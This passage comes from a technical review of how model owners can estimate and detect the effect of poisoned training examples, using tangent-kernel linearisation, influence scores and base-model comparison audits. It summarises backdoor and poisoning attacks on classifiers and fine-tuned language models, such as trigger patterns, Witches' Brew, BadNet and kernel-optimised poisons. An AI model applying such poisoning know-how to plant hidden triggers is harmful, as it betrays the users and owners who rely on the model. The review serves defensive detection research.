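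The output gap is the distance between the network's outputs and the linearised model's outputs on the training data. The bound on the run distance grows in proportion to training time without the pull, but with the pull the run distance is at most 2Lr₀/λ.

The bound on the output gap is much less helpful. It keeps growing with time, and even an infinitely strong ridge penalty leaves a bound of 2L²r₀t. This is because the proof compares the penalised network with a linearised model trained without the penalty. A strong penalty limits how much the network changes, while the linearised model keeps learning. An owner who adds the penalty to fine-tuning should therefore include the same penalty in the estimate.

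The team tested the idea on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, using Adam with weight decay and a cross-entropy loss. The theorems cover neither this optimiser nor this loss. The table gives results for CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and for SST-2.

| Strength of pull (λ) | Weight distance, CoLA | Output gap, CoLA | Weight distance, SST-2 | Output gap, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
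| 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 0.29 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.37 | 2.64 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.27 | 0.52 | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 3.40 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 2.52 | 2.79 |

The weight distance rises steadily as the pull gets weaker, as the theory predicts, but the output gap does not. On SST-2, the gap falls from 3.40 to 2.79 when the last of the pull is removed, even though the weights move much further. If the gap grew with the square of the distance, it would be about 12 times as large at the bottom of the CoLA columns as at the top, but it is only 1.4 times as large.

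The two models' predictions also differed substantially under the strongest pull. On SST-2, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how much their probabilities differ, was 0.32. If that is an average per prediction, it is comparable to one model giving a class 90% and the other 53%. The pull also reduced accuracy on CoLA, from about 80% to 75% at λ = 50. The results broadly support Rahimi Afzal and colleagues' conclusion that a moderate pull brings the models closer without much loss of accuracy, but a small distance between the models' weights did not guarantee a small gap between their outputs.

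Their separate check of the smoothness assumption is also weak evidence. They moved the weights in random directions and found that the model's sensitivity to its inputs rose by less than 2%. But the theorems concern sensitivity to the weights, and training does not move the weights in random directions.

### Does the kernel stay stable in larger models?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging measurements in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*. They use the tangent kernel to choose general training texts that should help a model in a specialist field. To justify calculating the kernel only once, they compared the kernel matrix before fine-tuning with the one after each pass over the data. They measured the cosine similarity between the two matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers, which ignores changes in the kernel's overall size.

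With LoRA training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on financial, medical, legal and psychological tasks, the similarity stayed above 0.99 in nearly all cases over 10 passes, and the lowest averages were about 0.98. Full fine-tuning gave slightly lower values, between 0.985 and 0.998 after 10 passes for four models on the financial task.

Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, save memory in fine-tuning by calculating gradients through only some of a text's token positions, which they choose using the tangent kernel. To support this use of the kernel, they report that the mean weight drift in LLaMA-3-8B stayed below 0.011 in every parameter group.

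In a model with 8 billion weights, a small average change per weight can add up to a large overall distance. If each weight moved by 0.0001, the full weight vector would move a Euclidean distance of about 9. Whether that is too far for the linear approximation depends on how sharply the network's output curves in the direction of training, which the average change does not measure. Kowsher and Chen treat the kernel as a guide to design, not as an exact description of fine-tuning.

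According to their theory, under idealised conditions, training through the last position alone can reach every fit to the training data that training through all positions can. But when they fully fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on mathematical problems, training through only the last 10 positions gave an average accuracy of 40%, compared with 83% for all positions. Matching the accuracy for all positions took about 300. They note that the theory describes converged training, and that a finite run needs more positions.

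Minoza and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about attention. They measured how far trained networks were from the infinite-width prediction on CIFAR-10. As width increased from 16 to 4,096, the distance fell from 246 to 57 for an ordinary network but rose from 3.7 to 12.6 for one with simplified attention. They argue that attribution methods based on the kernel therefore lack a sound foundation for transformers.

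This conflicts less with the language-model results than it appears to, because the theorem concerns the infinite-width limit, whereas Wang and colleagues measured how much the actual network's kernel changed during fine-tuning. Linearised retraining uses that actual kernel, which could be fairly stable even in a pretrained transformer far from the infinite-width limit. But at least for this form of attention, the theorem rules out relying on infinite-width theory for a guarantee.

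### Why a stable kernel direction is not enough

Even when the original and new kernels have a similarity of 0.99, the part of the new kernel perpendicular to the original is 14% of the new kernel's size. Wang and colleagues prove that training then follows the original kernel at a varying speed, with an added error term. At this similarity, their bound on the error term is about 14% of the original kernel's size times the output gradient's size.

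The suspect's effect depends on the conditional kernel, the part of the kernel that the clean data doesn't account for. This part can be far smaller than 14% of the kernel. In the curved version of the worked example, the kernel matrices for the two clean examples and suspect B before and after training have a similarity of 0.9995. But the conditional kernel s(x′, x′) triples from 0.04 to 0.12, and the predicted shift is 37% too large.

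The similarity score is also high when the examples' gradients point in similar directions. Suppose 100 gradients have equal length and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.61, the average that Tomihari found between features in one language model. Their kernel matrix then has a similarity of 0.998 with a matrix in which all 100 examples are identical. The score can therefore exceed 0.99 even when everything that distinguishes the suspect from the other examples has been lost.

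Real kernels seem to be concentrated in this way. Kowsher and Chen calculated an effective rank (the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one) for kernels at single token positions in three language models. It ranged from 1.5 to 5.2, so the largest eigenvalue made up 19% to 67% of the total. Cosine similarity mostly reflects whether the few directions with large eigenvalues change. The suspect's remainder is more likely to lie in the many directions with small eigenvalues, because the clean data usually covers those with large ones.

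The kernel's small eigenvalues also vary greatly with the data chosen. When Rahimi Afzal and colleagues drew five different samples of 32 training inputs, the largest eigenvalue ranged only from 0.0024 to 0.0035, but the smallest varied by a factor of about 640. Without a ridge, the estimate can divide by numbers as small as that smallest eigenvalue.

Wang and colleagues also compared kernel predictions directly with fine-tuning. In all three fields they tested, a classifier built from the kernel reached more than 90% of the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. This is a weak test, because the model would have passed it without any fine-tuning. On the financial tasks, the model without fine-tuning averaged 72.5% accuracy, the kernel classifier 71.6%, and the fine-tuned model 77.3%.

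### Learning rate, epochs and layers

In the linearised model, the learning rate η and the training time t are interchangeable when steps are very small, because only their product ηt matters. In a real network, a higher learning rate can lead to a different solution. Malladi and colleagues suspect this happened on AG News, a news classification task where the kernel classifier did well but fine-tuning with Adam did not behave linearly. They had chosen the learning rate that gave the best accuracy, which was larger than the task seemed to need.

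With Adam, the learning rate also limits how closely the run distance can follow the residuals. A step that moves each of P trained weights by the full learning rate η covers η√P. For a learning rate of 0.0002 and 16.8 million LoRA weights, that is 0.82 per step, even if the residuals are tiny. Later steps often cancel earlier ones, so the run distance is usually much shorter than the sum of the steps. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also reduces how far the weights move.

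Wang and colleagues varied these settings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After 50 passes over the data, the kernel similarity was 0.9989 at a learning rate of 0.0002 and 0.9983 at 0.002. At 0.02, training broke down completely. More passes therefore barely changed the kernel's overall direction at the two lower rates, but they can still increase the example distance. A suspect like B needs many passes to have its full effect. Each pass moves the weights further in a direction that the clean data barely constrains, so the linear estimate gets worse as the poison's effect grows.

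The kernel is a sum of contributions from the trained layers, so it depends on which weights are trained. Malladi and colleagues prove that, if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent behaves linearly, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel. Wang and colleagues found that LoRA also kept the kernel more stable than full fine-tuning did. After 10 passes on Qwen3-8B, the perpendicular part was 7% of the kernel's size with LoRA and 17% with full fine-tuning.

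Training different weights within the same layers can greatly change the kernel. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues trained either the attention query and value matrices or the key matrices in three layers of RoBERTa, using IMDb film reviews. Accuracy was 89.5% in both cases, but the kernel's condition number (the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue after adding a small ridge) was 1,277 for the query and value matrices and 9.6 for the key matrices.

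A low condition number makes the matrix inverse less sensitive to errors, but it does not show that the network is more linear. The smallest eigenvalues were almost always close to zero and the ridge was fixed, so the condition number depended mainly on the largest eigenvalue.

### Checks before trusting an estimate

The owner can first compare the predicted displacement with the run distance and with the displacements of some ordinary examples.

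An even better test is for the owner to move the weights by the predicted amount, without any training, and run the network. This weight change is a weighted sum of training gradients, so calculating it takes about one more pass over the data. In the curved example, the output on both suspects was predicted to reach the target of 1, but moving w by 10 raises the output on suspect B to 2, and moving w by 2 raises the output on suspect A to 1.2.

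The owner should check the outputs on the suspect and clean examples as well as on the query. In this example, the query's output is perfectly linear, so it shifts by exactly the predicted 5, and testing the query alone would reveal nothing wrong. If outputs on clean examples change when they were predicted to stay fixed, real training would have to correct them, and the query's output would probably change again.

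The owner can test for kernel drift by recalculating the ratio s(x, x′)/s(x′, x′) for the suspect and the query at each checkpoint saved during fine-tuning, leaving the suspect out of the clean data. This ratio is much more informative than the similarity of the whole kernel matrix. For suspect B, it falls from 2.5 to 1.44, which corresponds to shifts of 5 and 2.9. The true shift of 3.66 lies between them, as it must when the ratio falls steadily and the model keeps fitting its clean data. In a real network, the ratio may change less regularly, so the range is a rough guide to the uncertainty and can miss the true value.

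The output gap tests the whole approximation at once, and it should be measured on some queries that were not in the training data. Malladi and colleagues calculate it by putting the fine-tuned network's weights into the linear expansion, which tests only whether the outputs are linear between the starting weights and the fine-tuned ones. Solving instead for the linearised model's own weights also tests whether that model predicts where training ends up. In the curved example with suspect B, the first method finds no gap on the query, but the second predicts an output of 4 when the real model gives 2.66.

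The owner should compare the estimated effect with the gap between the linearised and deployed models' outputs on held-out queries. If the gap is typically 0.5, an estimated effect of 0.05 needs strong support from other evidence. Some of the error may cancel when the owner subtracts the linearised model's prediction without the suspect example from its prediction with it, but the owner can't tell how much from the gap.

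If any of these checks fails, the owner can linearise around a model trained without the suspect examples and repeat the displacement test from there. This shortens the distance the approximation has to cover. If the test still fails, the remaining options are paired retraining or a method that follows the training run step by step.

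## How well do these methods expose poisoned examples?

A model's owner may want to find a poisoned example among many others, or to measure the effect of a known one. Most experiments on poisoned models test only how well a method finds poisoned examples, and they use tens to thousands of them at once.

### One poison in an image classifier

The closest published test of the formula for adding one example is in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (Hayase and Oh, 2022). Hayase and Oh trained a residual network with about 10 million weights to tell trucks from deer in CIFAR-10 images. Their attack was meant to make the network label a truck as a deer whenever a faint striped pattern covered the image.

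Hayase and Oh calculated the empirical tangent kernel at the weights of a network trained on clean images. They used it to predict how often the attack would succeed, then trained real networks on the clean images plus the poisons.

| Poisons | Success predicted by the kernel | Success in the real network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | not given | 5.5% |
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% |
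| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% |

The prediction was badly wrong with one poisoned example but within six percentage points with 30. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the predicted and actual rates were both close to 100% and had little room to differ.

A success rate can also exaggerate an error in the predicted outputs. Suppose the network gives every truck an output of −1 and classifies any output above 0 as a deer. If the kernel predicts that the poison raises each output by 1.1, but the true rise is 0.9, the predicted success rate is 100% and the actual rate is 0%. We therefore can't tell from the success rates alone whether the kernel was moderately or very wrong about the outputs.

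Hayase and Oh expected some gap but did not separate its causes. The following explanations are interpretations:

- **Selection.** They had optimised the poisons to succeed against the kernel, which favours examples whose effect the kernel overestimates. A suspect example that nobody optimised in this way might have a smaller error.
- **Finite training.** The real run may have stopped before a single contradictory example had its full effect, as with suspect B in the worked example.
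- **Distance.** The predicted weight displacement may have been too large for the linear approximation.
- **Starting outputs.** Their formula leaves out the trained network's own outputs, as FreeShap's does.

The choice of reference weights mattered a lot. Hayase and Oh repeated the test with ten poisons optimised against other kernels. These attacks worked well on their own kernel models, but in the real network they succeeded only 11.3% of the time for the kernel at random starting weights and 23.1% for the infinite-width kernel, compared with 72.1% for the kernel at trained weights. The infinite-width kernel also did worse in the active learning experiments. Together, these results suggest that an owner should calculate the kernel from trained weights.

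### Matching poisoned queries to poisoned training images

*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses tangent kernels to build surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate a trained network. Each surrogate predicts a class from a weighted sum of the query's similarities to all the training images. To test surrogates on poisoned data, the team put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, relabelled those images as one target class and trained a network on the altered dataset.

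They measured faithfulness by Kendall's rank correlation between the surrogate's probability for the correct class and the network's. A value of 1 means the two rank all test images in the same order. With their main kernel, which divides out the lengths of the gradients, the correlation was 0.64 on clean images and 0.57 on images with the yellow square. In their experiments without poisoning, it was at least 0.70.

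They also used each kernel to recognise poisoned test images. They flagged a test image if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. Precision is the share of flagged images that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned images that were flagged.

| Kernel | Rank correlation on poisoned images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel, normalised | 0.569 | 99.99% | 100% |
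| Tangent kernel, not normalised | 0.125 | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Single-output kernel, compressed and normalised | 0.665 | 99.99% | 100% |
| Last-layer features only | 0.454 | 1.65% | 50.61% |

The unnormalised tangent kernel was almost perfect for detecting poisoned images, even though its surrogate's outputs correlated only weakly with the network's probabilities on those images. The last-layer kernel's surrogate correlated much more strongly, but the kernel was useless for detecting them. How well a kernel detects poisoned images is therefore poor evidence of how well it predicts the network's outputs.

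The flagging rule cannot help find an unknown poison, because the investigator must already know which training images are poisoned. A single poison also cannot trigger a flag, because the rule flags a test image only if it has at least three poisoned neighbours.

The recognition test used similarity alone, so it did not measure how much each poison contributed to a wrong answer. The surrogates split each prediction into contributions from individual training images. In the unpoisoned networks, Engel and colleagues never saw a few images dominate. They believe normalising the kernel spreads the contributions out. Even a large contribution would not equal the effect of removing the image, because removal would also change the weights on the other images, as in the three-weight model.

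### Starting from one wrong answer

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) is closer to an owner's situation, because it starts from a single misclassified test image and searches the training data for the cause. It uses EK-FAC influence to score every training image against the misclassified one. It then gives the test image a random label, alters it by blurring, rotating or recolouring, and recalculates the scores. A poisoned image's score should drop sharply, because the altered test image no longer shows the planted behaviour. The method repeats this with many alterations and flags any training image whose score drops far enough in nearly all of them.

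The team planted 125 to 500 poisoned images among 50,000 training images and tested three attacks. One spreads an almost invisible pattern across the image and changes the label. Witches' Brew also adds an almost invisible pattern but keeps the correct label. BadNet adds a small patch and changes the label. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming 350 poisoned images for BadNet on CIFAR-100 and 500 for every attack on CIFAR-10.

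| Dataset and attack | Poisons found | Flagged images that were poisons | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, invisible pattern | 100% | 13.3% | about 7% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | about 6% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNet | 99.1% | 17.6% | about 5% |
| CIFAR-100, invisible pattern | 100% | 2.9% | about 8% |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 62.4% | 2.1% | about 7% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNet | 96.9% | 37.3% | about 1% |

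Ordinary influence scores did worse. By the same calculation, plain EK-FAC flagged roughly 15% to 34% of the clean images, and TRAK flagged about half or more. On Witches' Brew, TRAK also flagged about half of the poisoned images, so it did no better than chance.

A false-alarm rate of several per cent may be acceptable for cleaning a dataset. When Li and colleagues retrained without the images that Δ-Influence had flagged, the attack's success rate fell below 5% in all six cases, with little loss of accuracy. Removing the images flagged by plain EK-FAC worked in three of the six. But most of the images Δ-Influence flagged were clean, so a flag is only weak evidence that a particular image is poisoned.

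The Witches' Brew results also suggest that a few poisons may have done nearly all the damage. On CIFAR-10 the method found only about 97 of the 500 poisons, yet removing everything it flagged ended the attack. Removing the other 403 poisons left the attack's success rate at 100%. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the first removal also took out more than 2,800 clean images and the second took out none.

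The method has to start from an input on which the model misbehaves. When it started instead from a known poison in the CIFAR-10 training set, it found 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poisons, and retraining did not stop the attack. A model owner who has found one poisoned example should therefore look for an input it affects before searching for other poisons.

### Finding poisons in fine-tuned language models

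For a language model, how well these methods expose poisoned examples can depend heavily on what the investigator measures on the query. Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of them poisoned. A trigger made the model answer wrongly, but only in certain contexts. The attack worked on 80.9% of the prompts meant to activate it.

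They ranked the training examples with TRAK and with TracIn. TracIn scores each example by adding up the similarity between its gradient and the query's gradient at several points during training. The table shows average precision, which is 1 if every poisoned example ranks above every clean one. A random order scored 0.105.

| What was measured on the query | TracIn | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| Loss over the whole reply | 0.481 | 0.089 |
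| Loss over the explanation only | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| Score of the answer token | 0.872 | 0.193 |
| Margin of that token over its strongest rival | 0.782 | 0.184 |

The attack changed the answer, so averaging the measurement over a long reply diluted the signal, and measuring only the explanation missed it. When TracIn used the answer token's score, about 84% of its 500 highest-ranked examples were poisoned. Removing those 500 examples cut the attack's success rate to about 5%, even though roughly 80 poisoned examples remained.

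TracIn may have done better than TRAK partly because it uses gradients from earlier in training, before the model had learned the poisoned examples and their residuals had shrunk. A simpler score that uses only the finished model's gradients reached just 0.221, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Other methods sometimes find poisoned examples better than gradient scores do. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test in which 5% of 5,000 instruction examples contained a backdoor. The clean and poisoned examples were very similar. Gradient-based methods performed poorly, but a method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision.

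### Screening by influence, then checking the text

Influence can also serve as a first filter before a closer look at the text. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, defend models that summarise documents against poisons that reverse the sentiment of a summary, insert abuse, change a fact or introduce social bias. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each training example's influence on 1,000 clean validation documents and keep the 20% with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.
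2. Check the summaries in this shortlist for reversed sentiment, toxicity, factual errors and bias, and flag any that fail.
3. Train the model to do worse on the flagged examples, which is meant to undo what it learned from them.

The tests covered nine models and fine-tuning sets of 5,000 to 30,000 examples. With 10% of the data poisoned, the shortlist contained 71% to 86% of the poisons. In a set of 10,000 examples, that means 710 to 860 poisons in a shortlist of 2,000, so only about 40% of the examples shortlisted by influence alone are poisons.

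After the text checks, 86% to 96% of the flagged examples were poisons. The reported recall is 84% to 94%, but this can't be a share of all the poisons, because it is 93% for one model and attack where only 86% of the poisons reached the shortlist. If recall is a share of the poisons in the shortlist, the method found about 80% of all the poisons for that model and attack.

The screen relies on poisons having unusually high influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisons evenly across high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The screen could also miss a single poison that affects only a narrow set of queries, because it may have little influence on ordinary validation documents.

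The third step removed the bad behaviour in about 85% of cases and took 14 minutes. Retraining without the poisons removed it completely and took 18 minutes. The third step saved much more time on the larger models, where retraining took several hours.

### What the investigator must already know

Δ-Influence needs a query that shows bad behaviour, so an owner who has not noticed any cannot start it. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) offers an audit for this situation that needs neither training data nor influence scores. The audit compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on prompts from 141 tasks. It first picks the three tasks on which the two models' next-token probabilities differ most, then searches the fine-tuned model's answers for a word or phrase that occurs in at least 60% of them and never in the base model's.

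The main test covered 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones meant to make the model insert a name, year or sentence into its answers to one task. The audit identified the right task for 56 models and a wrong task for one. The planted content appeared in at least 60% of the relevant answers from 53 of the models, and the audit identified the right task for 45 of these. It also flagged one of 30 clean models.

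More poisons made detection easier. When the researchers gave the second step the right task, it detected 15 of the 36 models with 10 poisons and 25 of the 36 with 50. A single poison would probably be even harder to detect, because it would have to put the same phrase in most of the answers to a task to be detected.

| Method | What the investigator starts with | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
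| Kernel similarity | A test image and a training set whose poisons are known | Whether the test image looks poisoned |
| Δ-Influence | One misclassified test image and all the training data | Suspected training images |
| Influence screen for summaries | The fine-tuning data, clean documents and a list of likely harms | Suspected training examples |
| Comparison with the base model | Both models and a list of possible tasks | A task and a suspicious phrase |

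These methods could work in sequence. Comparing models might reveal a bad answer, influence scores might then suggest which training examples caused it, and linearised retraining or real retraining could estimate how much each example contributed. Researchers have tested the stages separately, but when they are combined, errors in an early stage would carry over to later ones.

### One poison among 100,000 examples

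A detector that works well on heavily poisoned data can be almost useless for finding a single poisoned example. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The table shows how its results change as poisoned examples become rarer in a dataset of 100,000 examples.

| Poisons in the dataset | Poisons flagged | Clean examples flagged | Share of flags that are poisons |
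|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 1,000 | 0.09% |

With one poison, the detector raises about 1,000 false alarms, so even if it never missed a poison, the owner would have about 1,001 flagged examples, only one of them planted. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Precision figures from experiments with 10% poisoned data are therefore of very little use for predicting precision when there is only one poison.

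The same problem arose in the audit of instruction-tuned models. When Sun and colleagues searched all 141 tasks instead of a shortlist of three, they flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. If the tasks were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.85% per task would be enough to flag 70% of clean models.

Combining several tests helps only if they make different mistakes. If two independent tests each had a 1% false-alarm rate, both would wrongly flag about 10 of 100,000 clean examples. But scores based on the same gradients tend to be wrong about the same examples. The precision of Δ-Influence against BadNet rose from 49% to 67% when Li and colleagues used five misclassified images instead of one, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet with 10% of the images poisoned. Using ten did not raise it further.

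The position is much better for an owner who already has a good reason to suspect one example. Let q be the probability that it is a poison before the test, p_d the detection rate and p_f the false-alarm rate. After a positive result, the probability is

$$P(\text{poison}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{q\,p_d}{q\,p_d+(1-q)\,p_f}.$$

If the example came from an untrusted source and the owner gives it a 10% chance of being planted, a flag from the same detector raises this to 91%. For an example picked at random from the 100,000, a flag raises the probability to only 0.09%. The calculation requires the flag to be independent of the owner's reason for suspicion. If an odd phrase both made the owner suspicious and caused the high influence score, the flag adds less.

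### Ranking suspects is not measuring them

A ranking is useful if it puts the poisoned examples near the top, even if the scores are far too small to estimate their effects accurately, as TRAK's scores can be.

An accurate measure of each example's effect can rank poisons poorly. If an attacker plants more interchangeable poisons than the attack needs, the exact effect of each one is near zero, so ranking by that effect could put them below ordinary clean examples. A similarity score could rank them all near the top because they resemble the query and each other. Measuring the poisons' effect as a group avoids this problem, but the owner must find them first.

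An example with a large effect need not be malicious. An example written in good faith may be the only one that teaches the model a particular fact, so removing it would greatly change the model's answer to a question about that fact. The owner could not learn who wrote the example, or why, from even a correct estimate of its effect.

### Has anyone tested this on one planted example in a language model?

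No published study appears to have tested linearised retraining on a single planted example in a language model. The closest studies each leave out at least one part of that test. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues use linearisation to predict overall fine-tuning performance. *f-INE* (2025) defines influence using a hypothesis test that allows for randomness in training, and applies this method to Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on data with many biased instructions about Joe Biden and abortion.

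Speck and Shepard measured the real effect of one inserted text in *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), but did not test any method of estimating it. They trained 32 small language models from scratch, each with 124 million weights, using eight random seeds and four versions of the data. In three versions, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage about a real person, a similar passage about an invented person, or random characters. The fourth version was unchanged. Models with the same seed were identical up to that step, so any later difference came from the replaced row.

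The test for learning compared models that had seen one of the prose passages with models that had seen the other. Fifty steps after the insertion, a model predicted the passage it had seen better than the other models did, by about 0.04 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), and this held for all eight seeds. By the end of training, the test no longer detected a difference for either passage.

The effect may still have persisted, because the final comparison could reliably detect only differences of 0.025 nats or more for the passage about the invented person. If these figures are averages per token, as is usual for this measure, the 0.04-nat effect made the whole passage roughly 2,000 times as likely, and a difference too small to detect reliably could still have made it up to about 120 times as likely. The text also appeared only once, near the start of training, so a poison in a short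 fine-tuning run could have a much more lasting effect.

Speck and Shepard also conclude that the distance between two models' weights is a misleading measure of a training example's influence, because weights can move a long way without much change in what the model does. The distance between a model trained with an inserted text and the same model trained without it grew from about 1.4 after 50 steps to about 235 at the end, or 44% of the distance between models trained with different seeds. It was nearly the same for all three texts, including the random characters.
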